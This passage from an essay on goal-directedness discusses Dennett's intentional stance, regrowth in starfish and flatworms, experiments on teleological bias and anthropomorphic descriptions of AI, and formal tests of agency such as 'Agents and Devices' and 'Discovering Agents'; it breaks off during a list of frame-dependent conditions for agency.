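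The disagreement that is hardest to dismiss as verbal is about problems that no ancestor faced. Coyne says there would be something to talk about if organisms could adapt to changes that couldn't conceivably have occurred in their past, but he knows of no such cases. Emmons-Bell, Levin and colleagues had already described a possible one in 2019. They kept planarian flatworms in a solution of barium chloride, which made the worms' heads disintegrate. While still in the solution, the worms grew new heads that tolerated it. Flatworms are unlikely to have met that much barium in nature. But barium blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes, and the worms' ancestors may well have met other things that disturbed the same channels, so an old remedy may have happened to work. To find out, experimenters would have to try several kinds of damage that have no such precedent, and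 first predict which ones a worm should overcome if it has only the remedies that selection gave it.

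## Treating a system as if it had purposes

A biologist who wants to guess which injuries a flatworm can repair may find it helpful to ask what the worm is trying to achieve. She needn't believe that it is trying to achieve anything. She could say that people talk about purposes because it is useful, or just because it comes naturally to them.

She might mean that such talk is false but helpful, as it helps a navigator to imagine that the stars sit on a turning sphere. Or she might mean that talk of purposes is true if it is helpful for the right reasons. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defends a view of beliefs and desires much closer to the second.

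### Three ways to predict an arm

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he called stances. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of nature to what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do, whether by an engineer or by natural selection. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it should believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, he sometimes took this stance even towards a thermostat.

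To predict a starfish's new arm from the physical stance, we would have to calculate how every molecule in the animal and the nearby water will move. A perfect calculation would predict malformed arms as well as normal ones, but nobody could carry it out.

The design stance is much easier. Someone who knows how the red Mediterranean starfish normally regrows lost parts can predict a stub after three weeks and small versions of the missing parts after ten, without knowing anything about molecules. She will be wrong about the occasional stump that heals without regrowing, because she has assumed that everything works.

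From the intentional stance, we might suppose that the starfish wants a full set of arms and believes it is one short. It should then try another way to regrow the arm if we block the usual one, even if no starfish has ever needed to. It should also stop the growth if it wrongly comes to believe that the arm is back, as it might if a surgeon attached another animal's arm to the stump. From the design stance, we can't make these predictions until we know which signals start and stop the growth. The intentional stance therefore lets us predict what the animal will do in unfamiliar situations using only its supposed goals and information.

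Treating a starfish as if it wanted to regrow a lost arm probably doesn't give very good predictions. Regrowth depends on substances from the nerves, so an experimenter who cut off the supply would expect it to fail, whatever the starfish "wanted". It is also hard to say what the starfish's belief that an arm is missing would consist of, apart from the growth itself. Attributing purposes works better for the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near its young. If the plover wants to lead the predator away, its display should depend on where the predator is and how it moves. Okasha reports that the ethologist Carolyn Ristau found that it does.

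Dennett accepted that predictions from the physical stance override those from the design stance, which override those from the intentional stance. But the more reliable stances usually require far more calculation than anyone can do. We don't need to trace the light from a thrown brick to a person's eyes, and the signals from there to his muscles, to predict that he will duck.

### Real and as-if purposes

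The philosopher Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that Dennett counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett thought it was a mistake to go on to ask whether the object *really* has beliefs and desires, because there is no sharp line between real and as-if ones.

His comparison of beliefs with centres of gravity helps to explain why. A carpenter who takes a chair apart will never find its centre of gravity, but the chair falls over if we tip that point too far to one side. Dennett thinks that beliefs, unlike blood vessels, are not things in the head. When we say what someone believes, we are indirectly measuring a complicated set of dispositions. If real believers have no special inner item that other systems lack, then systems can differ only by degree, in how much of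 their behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs to them and how reliably we can predict it.

Okasha thinks this view may well be true, although it is out of fashion among philosophers. He points out that a blurred line still leaves clear cases on either side, so some explanations that appeal to beliefs and desires would be plainly wrong. If there were a sharp line between an animal with beliefs and one that behaved in every way as if it had them, no experiment could detect it.

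Others thought Dennett should have been stricter. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes that we may use concepts like wanting only when they bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat presumably fails this condition, since one mechanism already explains all its responses to cold. A healing wound comes a little closer to meeting it if, as Carrel claimed, contraction and the spread of skin can compensate for each other, because "It is closing the wound" covers both processes and a description of either alone doesn't. The case of a starfish's regrowth depends on whether it, too, can reach the same result by really different means.

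### Cells with agendas

In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) apply the intentional stance to cells and tissues. They think biologists are repeating the mistake of behaviourist psychologists, who refused to explain people's behaviour by their hopes, plans and fears. Biologists already find it helpful to think of antibodies as seeking something, but insist that this is only a metaphor. Levin and Dennett want them to treat cells, tissues and organisms as "agents with agendas (even if unthinking ones)". They see nothing mystical in this, because engineers have been building mechanisms with goals since the early days of cybernetics.

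In a passage quoted by the website Mind Matters (2020), they classify agents by the scale of their goals. A single cell's goals are about the size of the cell, and it can remember and anticipate very little. Tissues, organs, brains and swarms can "represent, remember and reach for bigger goals". This suggests that regrowth might involve both goals, with a cell at the stump aiming to close a gap and the tissue aiming to restore a form. But we would need evidence that the tissue aims to restore an arm, and that the arm isn't just the result of many cells each closing a small gap.

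Levin and Dennett expect practical benefits. They warn that if we ignore what cells can do for themselves, we will try to micromanage them into working organs and fail, according to *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), a short summary of their essay. The two-headed flatworms illustrate their point, because the experimenters altered the signals between cells and left the tissue to build the extra head. But leaving the work to the tissue doesn't require the intentional stance. Someone who presses a button in a lift also leaves the details to the machinery, and needn't suppose that the lift wants to go up. The design stance is enough if the tissue has a mechanism for building heads and we know how to trigger it.

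Their claims are also more modest than the word "cognition" suggests. The same summary quotes them calling cells "idiot savants" with no insight into their own talents. They also admit that treating parts of organisms as agents is "risky", a line quoted in a hostile blog post, *Why Imagining "Cognition All the Way Down" Does Nothing to Explain Morphogenesis* (2022). The complaint in the post's title is fair if someone offers the cells' agendas in place of a mechanism, but less so if the supposed agenda leads to an experiment nobody would otherwise have thought of.

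### Useful to whom?

How useful a description is depends partly on who is using it. A being that could calculate the path of every molecule in a starfish wouldn't need to mention the starfish's goals. We mention them because we can't calculate that much, and it would be strange if the starfish had goals just because of our limited ability to calculate.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection of this kind. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett replied that even an alien who could compute all the physical causes would miss something real if it ignored the higher stances. Dennett's example of a restaurant sign suggests what the alien would miss. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The alien could predict each crowd from the light reaching people's eyes, but it wouldn't notice that a red sign and a blue one mean the same thing,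 or that the meaning affects the crowd more than the colour or lettering does.

Dennett also offers a general test, under which a pattern is real if *some* description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form vertical bars. Listing all 900 dots takes 900 bits, a bit being a single yes-or-no answer. Stating the rule for the bars and then listing the dots that break it is much shorter if there are few such dots. Identifying one dot takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so nine wrong dots add only 90 bits. With 90 wrong dots, the list of exceptions alone takes 900 bits, so this method saves nothing, although a more efficient code could still use the bars to shorten the description. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right,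 no code can do so.

His most elaborate example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, a square will be on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stay as it was if exactly two are, and otherwise be off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid, so anyone who applies it can predict the next step perfectly. But certain groups of five squares, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and other shapes destroy them. Someone who knows this can predict much of what will happen without checking each square, as long as nothing else on the grid gets in the way.

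In principle, someone could build a computer out of such shapes and have it play chess. An observer who recognised it as a chess computer could predict its next move by asking which move was best, instead of following trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. This shortcut works even though nothing in this world is hidden and every square obeys only the original rule. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, which also finds patterns in people's lives, but he says nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, although people have by selling them.

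This is a good answer to the objection about usefulness. Although we need the shortcut because of our limitations, it works because of what the system is like. It is less clear that the pattern must be one of purposes. Someone designed the chess computer, so its purpose may belong to the designer, as a thermostat's may. And saying that a marble wants to reach the bottom of a bowl also predicts where the marble will go. Dennett can reply that talk of wanting adds nothing here, because the physical description is just as short. But if biologists found an equally short mechanical rule for the starfish's regrowth, then by the same reasoning, saying that the starfish has a goal would add nothing either.

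Dennett might answer that both descriptions could still pick out real patterns, since he allows for rival patterns in the same behaviour. He imagines two people who predict what a woman called Ella will do. They attribute slightly different beliefs to her and are equally successful over the years, but only one predicts that she will kill herself. Each treats his own mistakes as noise, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right about her beliefs.

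Two biologists could predict regrowth equally well, one by supposing that it aims at a normal form and the other that it aims to close gaps. On Dennett's view, both could be right. That seems too permissive, because an experiment on the stump might show whether the cells respond to a departure from the normal form or to a gap. He could reply that this experiment belongs to the design stance, but most biologists who ask about the goal of regrowth would want to know the result.

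### What the processes have in common

Okasha considers a more sceptical possibility, that people *project* goals onto living things. He starts with the variety of supposedly goal-directed processes. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a leg, and a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. The mechanisms are quite different, and we can't learn how one works by understanding another. Psychologists have also found that people tend to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps, then, these processes belong together only because they all remind us of a creature with a conscious goal, or of something designed with a goal in mind.

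Okasha's suggestion differs from Woodfield's view, which requires an inner state that resembles wanting. Okasha requires only that the processes strike us in a similar way, whatever their causes. He doesn't insist on this, but thinks it is what remains if goal-directed processes turn out not to share an inner mechanism, such as a representation of the goal.

But a difference in mechanism isn't enough to make the projectivist's case. Sundials and quartz watches both tell the time, although they work so differently that understanding one is little help in understanding the other. Dennett's chess computer would be playing chess whether it was made of silicon or gliders. The projectivist also has to show that the processes share nothing else that matters, which is harder. Many of them do return to a course after a disturbance, but as the marble showed, so do many things that nobody considers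 goal-directed.

Okasha finds a clearer case of projection in the hunting spider *Portia*. According to a 2011 book by Louise Barrett, which he cites, the spider needs only a simple rule about horizontal lines to reach its prey in its normal surroundings, although its detours look planned and it seems to study the ground before it sets out. Okasha concludes that explaining this behaviour by beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic and would make it harder to understand.

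Suppose an experimenter built a walkway with a conspicuous horizontal edge that led nowhere near the prey. A spider with a plan should ignore the edge, but a spider that follows the rule might go along it. If it did, the intentional stance would predict the spider's behaviour well in the wild but badly in the laboratory. Dennett could defend the stance by pointing out that it led people to a definite hypothesis, which they could then find to be false. This would be a better defence than calling the laboratory failures noise, which would hide what the experimenter had discovered.

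### When the metaphor breaks down

Biologists also describe evolution as if organisms were pursuing goals. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist might say that the workers eating them want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha regards this as a metaphor, because a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want this. The biologist means that natural selection favoured eating the eggs.

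He nevertheless thinks the metaphor adds something to talk of functions, because functions belong to single traits, while wanting belongs to a whole animal. Describing an animal as an agent therefore presupposes what he calls *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, reproductive success.

In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a form of the X chromosome that stops them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome, so they make far fewer viable sperm. This trait spread because it gets the X chromosome into more of the offspring, although it does the fly no good. A biologist therefore couldn't explain the trait by asking what the *fly* was trying to achieve.

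Such conflicts are usually limited because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them. In Okasha's view, the metaphor therefore captures a real pattern, even though the bee doesn't want anything. If regrowth, feeding and spawning all help the same starfish reproduce, it is useful to describe the starfish as an agent with a plan for its life. Anyone who describes it this way is claiming that its traits work together, not that it has a plan.

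### Triangles and sunshine

The psychological evidence for projection goes back at least to 1944, when Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. They showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a box with a flap that opened and closed. They asked the students only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, doing things like fighting and chasing each other.

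This is strong evidence that movement alone, without narration, can make people talk about purposes. But the students presumably didn't believe that triangles could be angry, so their words are poor evidence of what they believed. The pattern they described was also partly in the film, because Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements. A film of shapes drifting at random would probably have produced fewer stories.

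In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston tested whether physical scientists, who officially reject purposes in inanimate nature, show the same tendency when hurried. According to Bostonia's *the natural design default* (2013), they asked 80 scientists at universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT to judge whether explanations of natural events were true. One group had about three seconds for each statement, and the other had no time limit. The hurried scientists accepted more unwarranted purpose-based explanations, although they remained accurate on other kinds of statement.

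Kelemen's *human function compunction* (2009) had already found this pattern when comparing three speeds. Hurried participants were more likely to accept statements such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". They were no more likely to accept false physical explanations, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes, so hurrying hadn't simply made them careless. The British Psychological Society reports that time pressure affected humanities academics in the same way, and that they accepted about as many purpose explanations as the scientists did. *Means to an end* (2025) again found that people accepted more of these explanations when they had to answer quickly.

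The tendency seems to be real, and scientific training doesn't remove it, so biologists have a reason to be careful about their first impressions of a starfish. But the starfish may still have purposes, since people who see purposes where there are none can be right in other cases. The sun doesn't shine in order to nurture life, but natural selection may well have favoured regrowth because it restores arms. We also can't tell from the experiments whether participants who accepted a purpose were thinking of a mind, a designer or only the benefit.

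### Changing only the words

Recent experiments on descriptions of machines come closer to testing how purpose talk affects readers. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote two advertisements for each of 16 imaginary products. One used human terms, such as saying that the product knows or decides, and the other avoided them. In each of eight pairs, 954 participants chose the product that they would trust more, or that they thought would work better for its users. The human terms made no difference overall, though there were differences for some products. In the first round, for instance, between 54 and 64 per cent of the people who chose each of four products had read the version that made it sound like a thinker.

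For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave people several pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version said nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The final sample was 815 people, including 97 who instead read articles about the dangers of AI. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control, and whether machines will replace doctors and teachers.

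The researchers could distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence because they used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect of wording, and the other was inconclusive. The articles about danger did change opinions. On whether AI is good for society, the results fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. So the questions could detect a shift in opinion after a single reading, but the choice of words produced hardly any. Hou and colleagues note that years of exposure might have a larger effect, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still calls for controlled, long-term studies.

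Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, found that wording affected how responsible readers held an AI, but only for some readers. In their story, a program called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous cure for a cold. One version made the program the subject of active verbs, and the other presented it as a tool. The 122 students who passed the checks rated the program's responsibility from 1 to 100, averaging 49.9 for the agent version and 49.1 for the tool version. In the statistical model, students with little experience of AI held the program more responsible in the agent version, while more experienced students did not (p = 0.032).

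That result should be treated with some caution. In the model, the agent version also reduced the blame on the company, although the company's plain average was slightly higher in that version, at 72 against 69. The versions also differed in more than grammar. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew", so readers may have been responding to those verbs rather than to its place in the sentence. Petersen and Almor suggest that inexperienced readers are more inclined to see the program as human, but the students' scores on a questionnaire about seeing human qualities in things did not help predict their ratings.

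How much responsibility readers assign is also a poor measure of whether they attribute a mind. Petersen and Almor describe an earlier experiment in which people blamed a Mrs Smith more after reading "she toppled the candle" than after reading "the candle toppled". Other researchers replicated the result. Nobody doubted in either version that Mrs Smith had a mind, so wording can change blame without changing whether readers attribute one. People can also blame a machine that they consider mindless. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) found that people largely regarded AI systems and robots as unaware of what they did, however much responsibility they assigned to them.

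A few studies have measured more directly how human a machine seems. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants found an AI system more human-like, and held it more responsible for an artwork, when the story presented it as an artist rather than an artist's tool. Petersen and Almor also mention a study in which factory workers saw a robot as more human-like if they read that "Paul waits patiently" during the lunch break than if they read that "UR-5" had been switched to idle. A later study of technology students failed to replicate this, which may be because the students knew more about robots or because the methods differed. The "Paul" description also gave the robot a human name and called it patient, so the factory result shows little about the effect of active verbs alone.

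### Hearers and speakers

The claim that wording like "in order to" or "decides" leads hearers to infer a mind is easy to confuse with the claim that it commits the speaker to there being one. The experiments can support only the claim about hearers, and so far the support is mixed. Strong descriptions, such as calling a program an artist, sometimes make it seem more human. Smaller changes of wording often have no measurable effect on trust or opinions, and most of the studies included no questions about minds.

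Even a large and reliable effect wouldn't settle what the speaker is committed to, because people also infer what a sentence merely suggests. A speaker who knows what people will infer may be to blame for misleading them, but that is a different fault from saying something false. Null results wouldn't settle it either, because people might miss something that a sentence entails, or understand it and not change their opinion of the machine.

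An experiment on the speaker's commitment would have to test for contradiction. Researchers could show people two sentences, "The starfish is growing a new arm in order to restore its form, but it does not want anything" and "The starfish is growing a new arm, but no new arm is forming". If most people found them equally contradictory, that would be good evidence that a purpose clause entails a mind in ordinary English. If they rejected only the second, that would be evidence that hearers add the idea of a mind themselves. The researchers would also need to ask whether people took the purpose clause literally, since accepting it as a figure of speech doesn't show what it literally means.

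## Formal tests for goal pursuit

An experiment on sentences could show what "in order to" means in ordinary English, but we need to test a particular starfish to find out whether the clause is true of it. Computer scientists have proposed several tests that apply in principle to anything with inputs and outputs. Most start from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it, and are meant to measure exactly how much it helps.

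### Ten moves on a grid

Suppose a small robot on a grid can move one square left, right, up or down, and there is a target ten squares to its right. It makes ten moves, all to the right, and arrives. One model of the robot says that it moves at random, so each of these moves had a probability of 0.25. Another says that it is trying to reach the target but sometimes slips, so each move towards the target had a probability of 0.9. The goal model therefore beats the random model by

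(0.9 / 0.25)¹⁰ = 3.6¹⁰ ≈ 366,000 to 1.

The goal model's advantage over chance isn't decisive, because chance is easy to beat. In a third model, the robot follows the rule "always go right" and slips one time in ten. This model also gives each move a probability of 0.9, so it ties with the goal model.

We can separate them by moving the target to the robot's left. If the robot now goes left, the goal model still gives that move a probability of 0.9, but the rule gives it only about 0.033, a third of the remaining 0.1. One such move favours the goal model by 27 to 1, and ten such moves favour it by about 206 trillion to 1. If the robot keeps moving right, the same odds favour the rule.

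We still need to distinguish the goal model from the rule "send the command that points towards the target". We can do this by swapping the robot's controls, so that the command "left" moves it right. If the target is on the left, a robot that only follows the rule will keep sending "left" and get further away. A robot pursuing the target should start sending "right" once it has had a chance to discover the change. The table gives the probability of each command under the four models.

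| What happens | Random | "Always go right" | "Point towards the target" | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target on the right, robot sends "right" | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Target on the left, robot sends "left" | 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Target on the left, controls swapped, robot sends "right" | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.9 |

For a regenerating animal, the equivalent of moving the target is changing the situation so that the usual steps no longer produce the usual form. A starfish regrowing an arm might be aiming at a normal arm, or its cells might be following a timetable, such as adding tissue at a set rate for two years. Either way, the arm should turn out the same if nobody interferes. An experimenter could bring the target closer by grafting a length of another starfish's arm into the half-grown one, if the graft took. The arm should then end up too long if the cells are following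 a timetable, but stop growing early if the starfish is aiming at a normal arm.

A rule that only closes gaps between neighbouring pieces of tissue might also stop early, just as "point towards the target" still fit the behaviour after the first change on the grid. A longer graft would help to distinguish this rule from the goal of a normal arm. Suppose the ends of the graft match the tissue on either side, but the graft makes the whole arm longer than normal. If the animal is following the rule, nothing should happen, because there is no gap to close. If its goal is a normal arm, it should shorten the arm.

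### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this kind of comparison into a general test. The test needs a record of what the system sensed and did, and two lists of possible explanations. The *device* list contains rules that connect inputs directly to outputs. The *agent* list contains goals, each combined with a model of the surroundings and the assumption that the system usually does what best achieves the goal.

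The calculation takes each list and averages how probable its explanations make the recorded actions, giving more weight to explanations that were more plausible beforehand. If A is the average for agents and D the average for devices, and the two were equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | record) = A / (A + D).

The result is the probability that the system is an agent, for an observer who starts with those lists and weights.

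Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. The devices could respond only to their last move and to whatever was in front of them, which still allowed more than 10¹⁴ different rules. The test classified a system that went straight to a balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. It classified one that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, with odds of hundreds of millions to one. A system that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls. A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, with odds of about 98,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

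The result depends heavily on which explanations are on the lists. One system set out for a balloon and then turned towards another. If agents can never change their goals, the published figures give odds of about a trillion to one that the system was a device. If agents can switch goals, the odds are about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. So a system may be classed as a device only because nobody listed the right goal. The test also has no third option, so a system that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although neither list explained it well.

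Making the lists as long as possible doesn't remove the problem. If the list of devices includes every computer program, it includes programs that plan towards goals, so every agent is also a device with a somewhat longer description. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. But this can penalise devices so much that everything looks like an agent, so they also propose an extra penalty for agents. An observer who chose different penalties could reach a different conclusion from the same record.

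A thermostat is a borderline case by this test, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, contains a network that can suggest strong moves by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A description of the network's mechanism would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short, so Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for describing the network in terms of goals.

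### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this test considers only what a system actually did. A rock may block a pipe perfectly, but only because it happens to be the right size. The paper also points out that when a system has just two possible actions, its behaviour is already so simple that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description.

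"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow to block a wider one.

Their main example is a mouse that starts on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, these chances are reversed. An agent should start choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn this. Changing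 the ice in this way is equivalent to swapping the robot's controls.

The inputs to the test are a list of variables (here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese) and the results of experiments on them. The experimenter has to be able to change how each variable depends on the others, as well as its value on one occasion. The procedure looks for cases in which changing one dependence makes another change in response, and then makes two checks:

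- If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, does the choice stop responding to where the cheese is? If so, the choice was a decision that it made for the sake of its effects.
- If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, does the mouse stop responding to the ice? If so, its position mattered only as a means.

The output is a diagram that labels some variables as decisions, some as goals and the rest as neither. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best policy available and that no two agents share a goal. If a person and a robot assistant share a goal, the procedure wrongly treats them as one agent.

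By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But engineers who knew about the rewiring would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a program that learns by trial and error generally isn't an agent once it has finished learning, although the whole training process is. AlphaGo's network therefore looks like an agent by one test and not by the other, even if everyone agrees on how it works.

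The experiment with swapped controls can also be adapted to a starfish. Suppose a device removes two millimetres from the arm for every millimetre it grows, so that growing faster leaves the starfish with less arm. Another starfish loses the same amounts at the same times, however much it grows. If growth slowed in the first starfish but not in the second, the first would be responding to the effects of its own growth. It seems more likely that both would keep growing in much the same way, in which case the individual starfish would fail the test.

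But regrowth would probably be different if regrown arms had always harmed starfish, because selection would have favoured animals that did without them. So a starfish together with its evolutionary history might pass. This is close to Wright's condition that a process must occur *because* of what it tends to bring about, and it has the same awkward consequence, since it is the population that adapts, over many generations. Kenton and colleagues count it as an insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. That debt is also a reason to doubt that the starfish itself is an agent just because it passes when the process that created it is included.

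### How much a goal predicts

The test in *Discovering Agents* gives only a yes or a no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of degree. Its inputs are the system's behaviour, the variables that might be its decisions, and a goal, expressed as a function that scores outcomes. Researchers must also be able to try other policies in the same surroundings. If they don't know the goal, they can search a class of goals and take the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.

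A clumsy system can still have a goal, so the calculation doesn't assume perfect behaviour. For each level of success that the system could have, it constructs the most random behaviour that would achieve that level. It then picks whichever of these best predicts the actual behaviour, and compares it with pure guessing:

score = average log probability under the best goal model − average log probability under guessing.

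Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model then also gives that move 0.8, and with natural logarithms the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The robot that moved straight to its target would score ln 4 for each move, or about 13.9 in total, if no other route was as good. That total corresponds to odds of about a million to one. The earlier odds were lower because that goal model included occasional slips, whereas this measure uses the level of skill that fits best.

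The score is zero if the system's decisions can't affect the goal, and low if almost any behaviour would reach it. MacDermott and colleagues demonstrated the second effect on a small grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score fell because the goal was easier to reach. By this measure, a starfish's behaviour is no evidence that death is its goal, because it would die eventually whatever it did.

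Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeded or failed by accident, and perfect failure is as unlikely to happen by accident as perfect success. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

They also prove that if a decision is connected to a later outcome only through an intermediate result, the decision must score at least as high for the intermediate result as for the later outcome. In the case of regrowth, suppose that growth at the stump is connected to feeding only through the form of the arm. Then the growth must score at least as high for the form as for feeding, so this measure could never single out feeding as the real goal.

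The measure fails most clearly when someone chooses the wrong variables. Any system whose behaviour contains no randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so it would be pointless to measure how strongly a chatbot pursues the goal of producing its own words. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by asking about outcomes other than the system's own actions. The measure still can't detect a goal that nobody thought to include, and they warn that a low score may show only a lack of evidence. Someone also has to choose what to treat as a possible decision. If we choose the direction in which a marble rolls, a marble in a bowl can get a high score for the goal of reaching the bottom.

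The score also describes behaviour only under the conditions tested. The robot that always goes right gets full marks as long as the target stays on the right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from ones that merely happened to fit the behaviour. They also think examining a system's inner workings could help in the long run.

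### Reading beliefs into a dial

Nathaniel Virgo and collaborators ask when we can consistently describe a physical system as having beliefs and goals. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), Virgo, Biehl and McGregor match each internal state of a system with a set of beliefs about the outside world. The match is consistent if, whenever an input changes the state, the new beliefs are what Bayes' theorem would produce from the old beliefs and that input. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo add goals and require the system's actions to be the best ones for those goals, given its beliefs. For them, an agent is a system together with such an interpretation.

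A hypothetical box has two doors, a dial and a lamp, and there is food behind one of the doors. Each red flash of the lamp moves the dial one notch left, and each green flash moves it one notch right. The box opens the left door when the dial is left of centre and the right door when it is right of centre. We could take the box to believe that red flashes are twice as likely when the food is on the left, and green flashes twice as likely when it is on the right. After n more red flashes than green ones, Bayes' theorem then gives odds of 2ⁿ to 1 that the food is on the left. One notch left therefore matches a belief of 2/3, and two notches match a belief of 4/5. A green flash halves the odds and moves the dial back a notch, so the match holds. Given these beliefs, opening the left door is the best way to get the food when the dial is left of centre.

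But the same box fits other interpretations. If it takes red flashes to be three times as likely when the food is on the left, its odds are 3ⁿ to 1 and the interpretation is still consistent. Or it might take red flashes as a sign that the food is on the *right*. When the dial is left of centre, the box would then believe that the food is on the right, and opening the left door would be the best way to avoid it. We can't tell from the dial, the lamp or the doors whether the box is seeking food or avoiding it. As *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* points out, a system's beliefs may be consistent but wrong, and its dynamics alone don't determine the correct interpretation.

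Another result makes such interpretations seem easy to find. In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that the simplest of the best possible regulators of a system must in a sense be a model of it. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a new version for regulators that can't observe everything. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) summarizes this version as showing that whenever something can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. The beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and the theorem doesn't require the regulator to contain a representation. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) also warns that regulation can look purposeful when it isn't.

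The most sceptical result comes from *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024). It supposes that an observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, and looks for an imagined world and goal for which those responses would be best. It proves that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. If the system's behaviour contains no randomness, there is also an interpretation in which *only* that behaviour is best. We can construct one by attributing to the system, even a falling stone, the belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of achieving its goal.

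Even unlimited experiments on a system's outward behaviour therefore can't show that it belongs to a special class of things that goals can explain. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*, but Orseau and colleagues have a fairly good answer. A goal that just lists everything the stone does is no shorter than the list, so their test wouldn't favour it over a physical description. The test needs some goals to be much simpler than the behaviour they explain, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. But the test's result then depends mostly on simplicity, and McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework can't yet be used to judge which interpretations are better or more natural.

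### Boundaries and variables

All four approaches require someone to decide what the system is and which variables to consider. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is consequently no such thing as being an agent, full stop. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which they divide into four, and argue that each depends on a choice:

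- **A boundary.** When a person feels her way with a stick, we could count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
- **Being the source of one's actions.** The test for this in *Discovering Agents* can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
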